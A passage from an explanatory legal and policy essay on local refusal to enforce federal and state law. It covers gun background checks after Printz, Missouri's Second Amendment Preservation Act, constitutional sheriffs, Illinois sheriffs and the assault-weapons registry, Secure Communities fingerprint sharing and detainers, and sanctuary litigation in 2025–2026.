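Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, found nothing in the Constitution to stop Congress from enlisting local officers in a programme it had the power to create. He worried about emergencies such as an epidemic or a terrorist threat, when local staff might have to act before federal staff could arrive. He also predicted that the ruling would hurt the states it was meant to protect, because a Congress that could not use local officers would build large national bureaucracies. Justice Stephen Breyer pointed to Switzerland, Germany and the European Union, where the member states carry out much of the central government's law. Many people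 there think this protects local self-government by keeping the central administration small.

Under the ruling, local officers could still do the checks voluntarily, and most did. The Court declined to decide whether Congress may require states simply to hand over information, a question that has become more important as enforcement has come to depend on databases.

### A computer in place of the sheriff

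The FBI started the National Instant Criminal Background Check System on 30 November 1998, seventeen months after the ruling. A dealer now contacts the FBI, or in some states a state agency, which searches records of convictions, warrants and court orders and usually answers within minutes. If no answer comes within three business days, the dealer may complete the sale. The system handled more than 25 million checks a year in the early 2020s, and sheriffs could not delay them by refusing to search records.

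Congress had planned this change from the start, so *Printz* did not cause it. It is still an early case of technology replacing work that local officials had refused to do, and it supports only part of Stevens's warning. The federal government did take over the work, but it needed only a database and several hundred employees, a small staff compared with the country's thousands of sheriffs and police chiefs.

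The computerized background check still depends on local officials, because state courts and police supply most of the records it searches. In 2007 a student at Virginia Tech killed 32 people. He had passed the check when he bought his guns because Virginia had not reported a court order that disqualified him. Congress responded by offering states money to send in more records.

When a buyer turns out to be ineligible after the sale, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) is responsible for retrieving the gun, and it often asks local officers for help.

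Automation also changed what protects gun owners from the federal government. Under the interim scheme, a sheriff who feared a national register of gun owners could decline to send names to Washington. Federal statutes now provide the protection by forbidding the FBI to build such a register from background checks and requiring it to destroy approved buyers' identifying details within 24 hours. These rules apply everywhere, including in counties whose sheriff would willingly have helped compile a register, but they work only if the FBI obeys them and Congress keeps them.

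### Gun sanctuaries and Missouri's Second Amendment Preservation Act

In 2018 Effingham County, Illinois, declared itself a sanctuary for gun owners, borrowing the word from cities that limit their help with immigration enforcement. By 2021 more than a thousand counties had adopted similar measures or were covered by a statewide one. Most county resolutions only expressed opposition to gun laws, often state laws, and had little legal effect. In 2023 an Oregon appeals court struck down one county's stronger measure because it conflicted with state law.

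Missouri went further with its Second Amendment Preservation Act of 2021, whose text appears in *United States v. State of Missouri* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, 2024). The Act listed five kinds of federal measure as infringements of the right to bear arms, including special taxes on guns, registration, and any ban on possession by "law-abiding citizens". It declared these measures invalid in Missouri and gave the state's courts and police a duty to protect people from them. Because the Act defined a law-abiding citizen by state law alone, the term included people barred from having guns only by federal law, such as those with misdemeanour convictions for domestic violence.

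Private citizens could sue a police agency for $50,000 each time one of its officers knowingly enforced such a law. An agency faced the same penalty if it knowingly employed anyone who had enforced such a law as a federal officer. Only the citizen could recover legal fees after winning, so even a baseless lawsuit would cost a small department money.

The Department of Justice's *Response in Opposition to Application for a Stay of the Injunction* (2023) includes sworn statements by federal officials about the Act's effects. Frederic Winston, who ran ATF's Kansas City division, stated that the agency had 69 special agents in Missouri and 53 deputised local officers working with them. Within nine months, 13 of the 53 had withdrawn or restricted their work because of the Act. The highway patrol's intelligence centre stopped giving ATF background information on suspects. Several departments stopped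 adding data to the national ballistics network, which links shootings by comparing cartridge cases, and some that resumed added data more slowly. A supervisor in the US Marshals Service reported that local officers had joined operations to arrest fugitives and then left when someone found a gun. A state officer stopped a federal fugitive in traffic and then let the person go.

| 12 June to 15 December | Federal prosecutions in Missouri from ATF investigations | Defendants | Charges |
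|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 318 | 364 | 679 |
| 2020 | 285 | 380 | 788 |
| 2021, after the Act | 177 | 230 | 365 |

Winston conceded that the pandemic had probably contributed to the fall. But the pandemic had already begun by the 2020 period, when prosecutions dropped by only a tenth, so the Act is a plausible cause of much of the larger drop in 2021. The figures come from a party to the lawsuit, though, and include no comparison with a neighbouring state. The evidence on domestic violence is weaker still. In the first seven months under the Act, the FBI referred 159 people to ATF under the two federal domestic-violence bans. ATF sent none of the cases to prosecutors, but at the earlier rate it would have sent only about four.

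State legislators imposed the Act on police chiefs and sheriffs without giving local police more control over their own work. Many of the chiefs and sheriffs wanted to keep working with ATF, and several local governments sued to stop the Act.

The Justice Department sued too, and a federal judge struck the Act down in March 2023. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Missouri and six other states, upheld that decision in August 2024. It agreed that Missouri could withhold its officers' help from federal enforcement, but not "by purporting to invalidate federal law". The whole Act was invalid because every other provision depended on its declaration that federal gun laws were invalid. The court said Missouri could still end its assistance by lawful means if it was willing to "assume political accountability for that decision".

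Missouri replied that if a state may withhold its officers, a federal court may not question its reasons for doing so. Montana and 14 other states supported its appeal. The argument has some force because a task force loses the same number of officers whatever the statute says about the Constitution. Even the Trump administration partly accepted it. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2025) acknowledged that the difference between declaring a law invalid and not enforcing it is unclear in practice, and offered to let Missouri narrow the injunction.

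The administration still considered two provisions plainly unconstitutional: the ban on hiring former federal officers and the penalties for local officers who act as federal deputies. A state can refuse to let its officers become federal deputies, but if it lets them, it cannot punish their employers when the officers enforce federal law. The Supreme Court declined to hear Missouri's appeal in October 2025.

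Missouri's legislators have since struggled to pass even a lawful version. The state House passed a rewrite in 2025, but police from several towns testified against it and it stalled in the Senate. One chief called it "anti-law enforcement" (Iowa Public Radio, 2025). In 2026 its Republican sponsor, Bill Hardwick, removed the language that invalidated federal law and relied instead on the anti-commandeering rule. A House committee of eleven Republicans and five Democrats rejected the bill nine to three, according to KCUR's *Missouri House committee rejects revival of gun rights law already ruled unconstitutional* (2026). One Republican opponent, a gun dealer, objected that dealers would have to choose between breaking federal law and risking liability under state law. Another had consulted the police in his district, who did not support the bill. Local departments value the help they get from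 federal task forces, and this restrained Missouri's legislators even though the Constitution allowed them to act.

### The claim to judge federal law

Richard Mack took *Printz* to mean much more than the Court had held. In 2011 he founded the Constitutional Sheriffs and Peace Officers Association, which teaches that a sheriff outranks state and federal authorities within the county and may refuse to enforce any law he considers unconstitutional. Scholars trace the idea to the Posse Comitatus movement of a generation earlier, whose founder maintained that God had inspired the Constitution to raise white people above others. Mack rejects racism and violence and says he knows nothing about the founder. He estimates that his group has trained at least 800 sheriffs.

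The political scientists Emily Farris and Mirya Holman surveyed sheriffs with The Marshall Project, a news organisation that covers criminal justice, to find out how far the idea had spread. In November 2021 they emailed the survey to 3,005 addresses, close to the total number of sheriffs, and 576 recipients answered at least one question. The Marshall Project's *Does Your Sheriff Think He’s More Powerful Than the President?* (2022) reports the results.

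| Question | Sheriffs who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sheriff's authority supersede the federal or state government in the county? | 440 | More than 200 agreed and 132 were neutral |
| Would you "interpose" on behalf of residents against a state or federal law you believe is unjust? | 437 | More than 300 said they were willing |

Only a handful said they belonged to Mack's association, far fewer than agreed with his idea. The respondents' counties resemble American counties overall in population, racial make-up and voting, but sheriffs with strong views may have been more likely to respond. Even if every sheriff who did not reply rejected both statements, about 7 percent of the country's sheriffs would believe that they outrank the president in their county, and about 10 percent would be willing to interpose. The survey measured opinions, and few of the respondents have ever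 had to confront a federal agent.

Courts reject the claim because the US Constitution never mentions sheriffs and the Supremacy Clause makes valid federal law binding on every state. Sheriffs' powers come from state constitutions and statutes, which state courts interpret. The Supreme Court ruled against Wisconsin's judges in 1859 and Arkansas's governor in 1958 when they put their own reading of the Constitution above its rulings, and a county officer has a weaker case than either. States United's *Constitutional Sheriffs Fact Sheet* (2026) finds no valid basis for the idea that a sheriff's authority overrides that of other agencies in the county. Even *Printz* offers little support, because it protects the state from Congress and left Arizona free to order its own sheriffs to run the same background checks.

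People who violate a federal gun tax law can be convicted even if their state told them the law did not apply. A Kansas statute declared that federal law did not apply to guns made and kept in the state. Two men relied on it, one to make and sell silencers and the other to buy one. Both were convicted in federal court, and an appeals court upheld their convictions in 2018.

A defender of Mack's view would say that officers swear an oath to the Constitution and should not carry out orders that plainly violate it. Mack argues that an officer should have protected Rosa Parks from Alabama's segregation laws, and he condemns Jim Clark's attacks on civil rights marchers in Selma. But Mack's doctrine would have given Clark the same right to decide what the Constitution meant in Dallas County. Interposition also places the sheriff between residents and another law enforcement agency, which goes further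 than declining to help. Chuck Jenkins, a Maryland sheriff, told The Marshall Project that he hoped his deputies would never face federal agents at gunpoint.

A sheriff who thinks a gun law is unconstitutional can challenge it in court. In 2026, a Missouri sheriff joined a suit against the federal rules on silencers and short-barrelled rifles (Edwards, 2026, *Why This Missouri Sheriff Is Suing Over the NFA*). Printz and Mack also challenged a gun law in court in the 1990s.

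### Refusing the state's own law

In January 2023 Illinois banned the sale of many semi-automatic rifles and large magazines. Existing owners could keep the banned rifles if they registered them with the state police by 1 January 2024. The head of the state sheriffs' association estimated that about 80 of the 102 sheriffs would not enforce the registration rule (Meisel (2023), in *Sheriffs say they want no role in enforcing state’s assault weapon registry*). Dozens issued near-identical statements saying they would neither check whether guns were registered nor jail people arrested only for breaking the new law.

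These sheriffs had no anti-commandeering argument, because a county is part of the state. The legislature can give sheriffs duties, and state courts can order them to comply. Governor J.B. Pritzker warned that officers who did not do their work would lose their jobs, but an Illinois governor has no simple way to dismiss an elected sheriff. Attorney General Kwame Raoul told CBS News (*More county sheriffs say they won't enforce Illinois assault weapons ban*) that other agencies had overlapping jurisdiction and could do the work. The state could therefore use its own police in place of the sheriffs.

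It is also hard to prove that a sheriff has broken the law by refusing, because every police force decides which offences to look for. A sheriff can give unregistered rifles the lowest priority without disobeying a specific order. Jeremy Karlin, a county prosecutor who himself doubted that the ban was constitutional, thought sheriffs should enforce it while they challenged it in court. Sheriffs can also campaign against a state law without refusing to enforce it, as a group in Colorado did in August 2026 when it joined the NRA in opposing a training requirement for buyers of semi-automatic rifles (Knighton (2026), in *Colorado Sheriffs Join NRA in Opposing Training Requirements*).

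A sheriff does not always speak for the county. In DuPage County, outside Chicago, the elected board voted unanimously in October 2022 in favor of a statewide ban, and the sheriff announced his objections three months later. In a letter published by Rep. Casten's office (2023), members of Congress asked him what authority he had to disregard a state law and whether he had consulted the board. In White County, at the other end of the state, nearly half of adults have registered as gun owners, so the sheriff's promise not to enforce the ban probably did reflect local opinion.

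The sheriffs' refusal had little effect on the ban on sales, since the state can act against gun shops directly. It may have mattered more for registration. Courthouse News reported about 52,000 registrations shortly before the deadline, in a state with about 2.4 million licensed gun owners. Nobody knows how many of those owners had a banned rifle, and many may have been waiting for the courts to strike the law down, so the low figure does not show how many people chose not to register because of their sheriff.

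Refusal could be more dangerous when a state law provides for taking guns from a particular person. Colorado's "red flag" law lets police ask a judge to disarm someone who poses a danger. El Paso County opposed the law, and its sheriff's office had said it would seek such orders only in urgent cases. In June 2021 deputies arrested Anderson Aldrich over a bomb threat, but nobody asked for an order. In November 2022 Aldrich shot and killed five people at a gay nightclub in Colorado Springs. An order lasts 364 days, so one issued in June 2021 would have expired before the attack unless a judge had renewed it.

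## Automatic fingerprint sharing under Secure Communities

In 2008 the federal government began a programme called Secure Communities, which used the fingerprints that local police take from people they arrest to find people it could deport. The programme connected two federal databases without giving sheriffs any new duties, and local police could no longer decide whether the immigration agency learned of an arrest. Sheriffs could stop running background checks on gun buyers because the checks were extra work that Congress had given them, but they need fingerprint results themselves and so cannot easily stop fingerprinting the people they arrest.

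### From arrest to detainer

When a jail books someone, its staff send the person's fingerprints through a state bureau to the FBI, which replies with any criminal record and outstanding warrants. Before Secure Communities, the FBI searched only its own criminal records, as ICE explained when it extended the programme to all of Florida. ICE usually relied on people to identify foreign prisoners. Earlier programmes depended on a police officer or an ICE agent interviewing each prisoner, according to *Apprehension and educational outcomes among Hispanic students in the United States*. A sheriff who disliked deportation could tell deputies not to ask about immigration status or call ICE, and could keep its agents out of the jail.

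Under Secure Communities, the FBI forwards every set of prints to ICE's parent department, DHS, which searches its immigration records for a match. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Secure Communities Task Force Report* explains that prints match only if an immigration official has previously taken the person's fingerprints. The search may therefore miss someone who crossed the border unseen and may return a match for an immigrant who is in the country legally. Under ICE's 2009 operating procedures, staff at a support centre then determine the person's immigration status and report to the FBI and an ICE field office, which can send the jail a detainer.

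| Step | Could the sheriff refuse before the programme? | Could the sheriff refuse under it? |
|---|---|---|
| Jail sends fingerprints to the FBI | Yes, but the jail would lose the criminal check | Yes, at the same cost |
| Immigration agency learns of the arrest | Yes, by not calling ICE or admitting its agents | No, the FBI forwards the prints automatically |
| ICE checks the person's status and issues a detainer | No, this was a federal decision | No |
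| Jail holds the person for ICE or gives notice of release | Yes, though many sheriffs thought otherwise | Yes, as courts confirmed in 2014 |

Jails could hardly refuse to send fingerprints, because doing so could lead them to release someone wanted for murder in another state. *Effects of Sanctuary Policies on Crime and the Economy* (2017) found that every sanctuary jurisdiction was still sending fingerprints.

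Sheriffs could no longer shield prisoners from the immigration check, but local officers still controlled whom they arrested, and the link made those arrests more consequential. An officer who wanted someone deported, or who was biased against a group, could make arrests for minor offences, and the check would follow automatically. *Apprehension and educational outcomes among Hispanic students in the United States* cites earlier research that found the programme made police more likely to arrest Hispanic people.

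### The attempts to opt out

ICE activated the first link in Harris County, Texas, in October 2008. By the end of September 2011, the system had processed more than 11 million fingerprint submissions and found 692,788 matches, leading ICE to deport more than 142,000 people, according to the American Immigration Council's *Secure Communities*. That is about one match for every sixteen submissions and one deportation for every five matches.

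Congress had paid for the programme to find people convicted of crimes, with priority for violent crimes. But it checked everyone fingerprinted in jail, including people who had not been convicted. State and local officials complained that ICE was not concentrating on serious criminals. They also feared racial profiling and worried that immigrants would stop talking to the police.

Many of them believed they could leave. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Communication Regarding Participation in Secure Communities* (2012) traces the confusion to ICE itself. The agency had signed agreements with the states, modelled on those for its voluntary programmes. All 42 that the inspectors reviewed let either side withdraw on 30 days' notice. Between August 2009 and October 2010, officials produced seven different definitions of participation:

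- In August 2009, ICE stated that it did not require any state or local body to take part.
- In March 2010, it expected every jurisdiction to join by 2013. A county that objected to the immigration check would have to keep its prints from the Justice Department altogether.
- In April, it told counties they could decline to receive the immigration results, though ICE would still get them.
- In July, it offered full participation, limited participation or a postponement until 2013.
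- In August, it suggested that it might remove an objecting county from the plan.
- In September, the Homeland Security secretary, Janet Napolitano, told Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren how a police force could decline to join.
- In October, ICE's lawyers drafted an argument that the programme would be mandatory by 2013.

Lofgren accused officials of misleading her and asked for an investigation. She quoted an ICE official's email from 2009 promising to keep calling the programme voluntary "until such time as localities begin to push back on participation". The inspectors found no evidence of intentional deception and blamed poor leadership. In November 2009, senior staff had received a memo meant to settle whether participation was voluntary, but they did not understand it and never passed it to the director. Poor leadership explains much of the confusion, but the email suggests that at least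 one official expected to stop calling the programme voluntary once localities resisted.

In 2011 Illinois, Massachusetts and New York tried to end their Secure Communities agreements with ICE, the San Diego Reader reported. Fifty New York state legislators had asked their governor to withdraw, according to the *Letter from Senator Serrano to ICE Director John Morton* (2011). On 5 August ICE cancelled all the agreements and said it had never needed them (AILA's *ICE Terminates Secure Communities MOAs, Reaffirms Nationwide Rollout by 2013*, 2011). Fingerprint sharing was then running in 1,508 of 3,181 jurisdictions, according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Task Force on Secure Communities*.

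In a letter to governors quoted in Colorlines' *DHS Tells States*, Morton reasoned that once a state had voluntarily sent fingerprints to the federal government, it had no say over "one part of the federal government" sharing them with another. ICE relied on a 2002 law giving immigration authorities access to federal police records that bear on whether someone is deportable. The anti-commandeering rule offered the states little help because Congress had not ordered sheriffs to do anything here, whereas in *Printz* it had ordered them to search records. The states had agreed to a criminal check, and ICE maintained that they could not limit their consent to that purpose.

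The link covered every jurisdiction by 22 January 2013, according to ICE's archived page *Secure Communities*. ICE had moved reluctant jurisdictions towards the end of its activation list, so their objections delayed their inclusion but did not prevent it.

### The detainer becomes the point of refusal

Some local governments had already begun to limit the next step, holding people at ICE's request under what are called detainers, which local staff still had to carry out. In 2010 Santa Clara County, California, barred its staff from using county money to arrest people solely for civil immigration violations. San Francisco's sheriff announced in 2011 that he would stop holding people for ICE after arrests for minor crimes. Cook County, which includes Chicago, told its sheriff to decline detainers unless the federal government agreed in writing to pay the full cost, although a federal regulation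 says it will not. New York City and Washington, DC, adopted limits in 2012, and a California statute restricted detainers statewide from January 2014.

Other counties thought they had to honor detainers because the federal regulation says a police agency "shall maintain custody" of the person for up to 48 hours, excluding weekends and holidays. Two court rulings in the spring of 2014 changed their minds.

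The first concerned Ernesto Galarza, a US citizen born in New Jersey, whom police in Allentown, Pennsylvania, arrested in November 2008. He was working on a building site where the contractor had sold cocaine to an undercover detective. Under the older system, the detective herself telephoned ICE with his details. An ICE agent then sent Lehigh County's jail a detainer describing him as a suspected citizen of the Dominican Republic. A surety company posted his bail on Friday, but the jail kept him. He told staff that he was a citizen and that his driving licence and Social Security card were in the wallet they had taken, but a counsellor refused to look. ICE officers questioned him on Monday and lifted the detainer at 2.05 p.m., and the jail released him more than six hours later. A jury later acquitted him of the drug charge.

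When Galarza sued, the county argued that it had only obeyed federal law. A federal appeals court rejected that defence by two votes to one in March 2014 in *Galarza v. Szalczyk* (Fuentes, 2014). The regulation repeatedly calls a detainer a request, and Judge Fuentes read "shall" as a limit on how long a willing jail could hold someone. ICE had itself told Santa Clara County in 2010 that detainers were requests. Fuentes added that mandatory detainers would breach the anti-commandeering rule, because the federal government would be ordering counties to imprison people at their own expense. The county had been free to ignore the detainer, so it could not blame ICE for its decision to comply.

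Judge Maryanne Trump Barry dissented. She thought the court should not have decided so large a question without hearing from the federal government, which was not a party to the appeal. She also asked how a jail was supposed to judge whether ICE had good grounds for each request. Lehigh County later paid $95,000 in damages and legal fees and stopped holding people on detainers, according to the ACLU's *Galarza v. Szalczyk*.

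The second ruling, which went further, concerned Maria Miranda-Olivares, who was in the Clackamas County jail in Oregon in March 2012 for violating a restraining order. Her family could have freed her by paying $500, but jail staff told her sister four or five times that the detainer would keep her in jail anyway. After two weeks she pleaded guilty to one charge and received a 48-hour sentence, which she had already served. The jail held her for another 19 hours until federal agents picked her up.

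In *Miranda-Olivares v. Clackamas County*, Judge Stewart (2014) treated each period of extra detention as a new arrest. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures, therefore required the jail to have probable cause to believe that Miranda-Olivares was deportable, but ICE had ticked a box stating only that it had opened an investigation. Stewart held the county liable, although she rejected two other claims because the county's misreading of the regulation was reasonable and in good faith.

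The Congressional Research Service's *May States and Localities Hold Aliens Pursuant to Immigration Detainers?* distinguishes *Galarza*, which was about whether ICE could compel a jail to hold someone, from *Miranda-Olivares*, which was about whether a jail that agreed could still violate the prisoner's rights. *Miranda-Olivares*, the Oregon ruling, probably changed more behaviour, because it gave sheriffs who had no objection to deportation a financial reason to refuse. As a trial court's decision, it did not bind other courts, but its influence spread quickly. The Clackamas County Sheriff's Office stopped holding people on detainers alone within days. In neighbouring Washington State, the Clark County Sheriff's Office did the same, and its *Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) Detainers (Form I-247)* cited the case. By July the ruling had reached Florida, where the Broward Sheriff's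 Office's *Immigration Detainers* (2014) told staff that they needed probable cause.

### How many deportations local refusal prevented

David Hausman measured the effect of these refusals in a study that the Immigration Policy Lab (2020) summarised. He defined a sanctuary policy narrowly, as a rule against holding people past their release date for ICE. His data covered 369,388 deportations between November 2008 and December 2015 that began with a local arrest. He focused on 296 large counties, which accounted for more than four-fifths of these deportations. Between 2010 and 2015, 140 of these counties adopted a sanctuary policy or came under a state one.

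Hausman compared changes in deportations in those 140 counties with changes in the rest. The two groups had looked similar beforehand and diverged within a few months. Deportations after local arrests fell by about a third in the sanctuary counties, and by half among people with no criminal convictions. He found no measurable fall among people convicted of violent crimes. Many sanctuary policies let jails hand such people over, and ICE could easily find those serving sentences in state prisons before their release.

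He estimated that the policies prevented about 22,300 deportations from 2013 to 2015. By the Immigration Policy Lab's own figures, only about 3,300 of the people spared had never been convicted, which contradicts its conclusion that the policies mostly spared people without convictions. Deportations fell by the largest percentage in that group, but most of the people spared had a criminal record, presumably for non-violent offences in most cases. Critics who say that sanctuary policies protect offenders are right about those 19,000 people, although few of them seem to have been the violent offenders whom the critics usually describe.

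To study crime, Hausman used data from 224 large counties that reported figures every month. Sanctuary policies had no measurable effect on crime rates. They also did not help the police solve more crimes, which weakens supporters' argument that immigrants will come forward as witnesses once the local jail stops working with ICE.

This evidence is much stronger than a simple comparison of sanctuary counties with others because it tracks changes over time. Sanctuary counties and others differ in many ways. *State sanctuary policies and the immigration enforcement activities across US counties* found, for instance, that counties in states without sanctuary laws were more likely to have 287(g) agreements and Republican governors. Hausman's method removes the effects of differences that stay constant and of national changes that affect all counties equally.

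The method cannot separate the effects of sanctuary policies from other changes that happened only in sanctuary counties at about the same time. *Sanctuary Cities and Crime* (2020) raises this problem for crime in California, which has many sanctuary cities and where crime was already falling. ICE might also have moved agents away from counties it expected to be unhelpful, which would explain some of the fall in deportations. Because many policies took effect in 2014 and the data end in 2015, the study provides little evidence on whether the effects lasted. An average effect near zero can also hide a small rise in crime, and it does not lessen the harm to the victim of someone whom a jail released.

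The estimate of 22,300 also depends on whether ICE agents later found the released people at home. If they found some of them, the policies delayed those deportations but did not prevent them. In 2014 and 2015, 55 percent of the deportations ICE started inside the country began with a local arrest. Agents had less reason to go looking for people in those years than they have had since 2025, because the Obama administration was narrowing its enforcement priorities.

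### Whether the link reduced crime

The government had promised that Secure Communities would make people safer. Researchers could test this because the government could not activate every county at once. In *Does Immigration Enforcement Reduce Crime?*, Miles and Cox (2014) compared changes in crime in counties where the program was active with changes in counties still waiting for it. They also used monthly counts of people ICE detained from each county to see whether crime fell further where ICE detained more people.

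By then the programme had led to about a quarter of a million detentions, and Miles and Cox found no observable effect on the overall crime rate. According to NYU Law's *Borderline Value*, they concluded that the programme had not achieved its central purpose.

ICE started the program in counties that were willing to join and, according to one official, in those where it expected to find the most deportable criminals. This would distort the results if crime in those counties was already rising or falling faster than elsewhere. The program may also have reduced crime by too little to show up in county statistics. Even so, Miles and Cox found no fall in crime under a policy that added deportations, which fits Hausman's finding of no rise under policies that reduced them.

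Supporters of the programme judge it by the number of offenders it removed. Vaughan (2026), who criticised sanctuary policies in testimony to the Senate, credits it with helping to raise deportations of criminals from inside the country. By September 2017, ICE had counted more than 363,400 deportations through the programme of people it classes as criminal aliens. Fingerprint sharing was therefore good at finding people. This does not conflict with the crime studies, since many of those people might never have committed another offence.

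### Suspension, return and operation today

In November 2014 Napolitano's successor, Jeh Johnson, ended the programme. In *Secure Communities*, Johnson (2014) gave as reasons the refusals by governors, mayors and police and the court rulings, of which he cited *Miranda-Olivares* first. He told ICE to ask jails to notify it of a release instead of holding the person longer, and to do so mainly for people convicted of listed crimes. In special circumstances ICE could still ask a jail to hold someone, but it had to state that the person was under a final deportation order or give other probable cause. Local officials had failed to change the programme by trying to leave it in 2011, but they succeeded three years later by declining detainers, with help from the courts.

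Johnson's new arrangement, the Priority Enforcement Program, still relied on the fingerprint link, so the main restraint was now the federal government's own decision about whom to pursue. On 25 January 2017, five days after his first inauguration, President Trump restored Secure Communities by executive order. DHS cancelled Johnson's memo the following month. ICE did not have to ask counties for permission or reconnect any database, because the FBI had never stopped forwarding the prints.

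ICE has also adapted to the Oregon ruling. According to the ICE page, the agency typically issues detainers when it has probable cause to believe someone is deportable. This weakens a county's argument that holding the person would violate the Fourth Amendment, but under *Galarza* the county can still refuse without giving a reason.

Automatic fingerprint sharing continues, and the American Immigration Council's *Immigration Detainers* describes it as mandatory. Judicial Watch's *Amid Spike in Detainers ICE Takes Custody of Only 14%*, citing figures from Syracuse University, reports that the number of detainers rose to between 650 and 720 a day in early 2025, from about 380 in a comparable period under President Biden. Many sheriffs now do more than respond to detainers. ICE had 1,412 active 287(g) agreements by February 2026, compared with 45 signed in 2019, according to GBH's *Little-used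 ICE agreements with local police have exploded under Trump* (2026). In a county that still refuses to cooperate, ICE can learn from the fingerprints that someone it wants is in the jail, but the sheriff can decline to say when that person will be released.

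## Sanctuary jurisdictions in 2025 and 2026: court rulings and arrest figures

Sanctuary laws are state or local laws that limit officials' help with federal immigration enforcement. A sheriff who will not tell ICE when a prisoner leaves jail is often following one. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration asked courts to strike these laws down and tried to cut off money to the governments that kept them, but it lost most of the cases. ICE took far fewer people from jails in states with strict laws, but in Massachusetts it arrested so many people outside jails that the state's total was above the national average.

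### What Illinois forbids and what it allows

Illinois has some of the strictest rules. The Justice Department challenged four sets of them: the state's TRUST Act and Way Forward Act, Chicago's Welcoming City ordinance and Cook County's policy on detainers (Cutinello, 2025, *Trump administration Lawsuit challenging Illinois' sanctuary policies dismissed as unconstitutional*). Under the state attorney general's guidance, as described in *New ICE arrest data show the power of state and local governments* (Kang-Brown and Nam-Sonenstein, 2025), police officers may not hand anyone over to an immigration agent or let an agent speak to a prisoner, even by telephone. They may not let agents use their buildings, equipment or non-public databases for immigration enforcement. They also may not transport people for ICE or control traffic around its operations.

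The rules have narrow exceptions, for example when ICE has a criminal arrest warrant. Illinois police still arrest people for crimes and send their fingerprints to the FBI, so ICE still learns who is in jail. Federal agents can still make arrests in the state on their own. Every police agency must report how it responded to each request from immigration agents, and the state publishes this information. Residents can therefore check whether their police follow the law, which Portland's council could not do with the FBI's terrorism task force.

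Other states allow more cooperation. Connecticut lets jails honour detainers for people convicted of certain crimes. A New Jersey law signed in March 2026 has exceptions for people charged with serious crimes and people under a deportation order. Some states have gone further than Illinois and tried to control federal agents' conduct by banning masks or requiring name badges. Courts have treated those laws very differently.

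### The federal case against sanctuary laws

Both sides accept that federal immigration law displaces conflicting state law. The Justice Department argues that a state creates such a conflict when it orders all its officers to turn ICE away, because the order obstructs a system that Congress designed. The department told a court in New York that it wanted only to remove the obstacles the city had put up, not to force the city to take part in enforcement. On this view, a city should not forbid a willing jailer to telephone ICE or discipline him for doing so.

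The department's best statutory support is section 1373 of the immigration code (8 U.S.C. 1373), enacted in 1996. It bars state and local governments from restricting their officials from sharing information with immigration authorities "regarding" a person's citizenship or immigration status. The department reads "regarding" broadly enough to cover facts such as a release date or a home address. In *Printz*, the Supreme Court left open whether Congress may require states to hand over information, and a telephone call burdens a jail much less than two days of detention. The department also complains of discrimination, because sanctuary laws forbid police to give ICE help that they routinely give other police forces.

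One argument for handing people over to ICE in jail is that arrests at home or in traffic can be more dangerous for agents and bystanders. In August 2026 an ICE official complained that a Maryland jail had released two young men after prosecutors dropped the charges against them. ICE later arrested both in traffic stops, according to Stateline's *Sanctuary policies are keeping prisoners in local jails away from ICE*.

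The safety argument is strongest for people with violent records, but jails already hand over many of them. An analyst at the Migration Policy Institute told Stateline that jails generally respect a detainer when someone poses a real threat. The administration has also used weak examples. In March 2026 it publicised the case of a New Jersey man charged with sex crimes against a child and claimed he might have qualified for release under state policy, but court records show he never left jail. Supporters of sanctuary laws also make safety claims, such as the Brennan Center's argument, in a brief described in Grawert (2026), *Court Says Local Police Can't Be Forced to Spend Resources*, that Boston's policy makes the city safer. Hausman's 2020 study found no measurable effect on crime in either direction.

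### Threats to withhold money

Five days after his 2017 inauguration, President Trump ordered officials to withhold federal money from sanctuary jurisdictions. William Orrick, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the order. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agreed because Congress controls federal spending, CalMatters (2018) reported. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld a narrower policy that attached immigration conditions to certain grants, but the Ninth rejected it, according to Worthy News' *SCOTUS dismisses "sanctuary city" cases at Biden's request*. The Supreme Court dismissed the cases about the grant policy in 2021 without deciding them.

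Trump issued similar orders in 2025, and San Francisco sued again on 7 February. Orrick blocked the new orders in April, finding that they violated the separation of powers, the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions, and the Fifth and Tenth Amendments (JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump's withholding of federal funds from sanctuary jurisdictions*). The president then repeated the threat in another executive order, so in May Orrick clarified that his ruling covered it too. In August he extended the ruling to Boston, Chicago, Denver, Los Angeles and 30 other places, KQED reported.

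This protection may not last. When the Ninth Circuit heard the government's appeal in December 2025, two of the three judges sounded sceptical of Orrick's order (Bloomberg Tax, *Trump Can't Escape Sanctuary City Funding Fight, Judge Says*). Trump-appointed judges asked San Francisco's lawyer whether the new orders required agencies to cut any funding (Daily Journal, *9th Circuit appears ready to lift block on Trump sanctuary-city funding order*, 2025). By September 2026 the court had still not ruled and the injunction remained in force, according to *Federal Litigation Between the U.S. Government and Sanctuary Jurisdictions*, a tracker from the Immigrant Legal Resource Center, an advocacy group.

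Federal departments also wrote conditions into individual grants, and local governments have had firmer success against these. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit largely upheld an order that stops the housing and transport departments from imposing such conditions on dozens of local governments and agencies. It held that most of the conditions "far exceed the limited authority set out by Congress", according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Ninth Circuit protects billions in federal funding to cities and counties*. San Francisco alone receives about $240 million in housing grants and $2 billion in transport grants that carried these conditions.

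The federal government sometimes kept up the pressure after losing in court. In September 2025 a federal judge permanently barred the disaster agency, FEMA, from requiring a group of states to help with immigration enforcement in return for grants. Its parent department, DHS, kept putting the same conditions in new grants, with a clause that they would take effect if a higher court lifted the ban. The judge ordered it to stop. The government then reduced the states' awards. The states sued again and won, and the government eventually dropped its appeals in both cases. In July 2026 the states sued a third time, over conditions in more recent grants. A large state can afford a new lawsuit every year more easily than a small county can.

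Most of these rulings rest on the president having acted without Congress. Congress could itself attach immigration conditions to grants, within the limits the Supreme Court has set.

### The suits against the laws

In July 2025, Judge Lindsay Jenkins dismissed the Justice Department's suit against Illinois, Chicago and Cook County, the department's first big test in court. She considered section 1373 first. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of Illinois* explains that she read it to cover only a person's legal status, which the Illinois statutes let officials share. One part of Chicago's ordinance did restrict sharing that status, but this did not change the result, because under *Murphy*, the 2018 sports betting case, a federal law can displace state law only if it regulates private actors, and section 1373 regulates governments.

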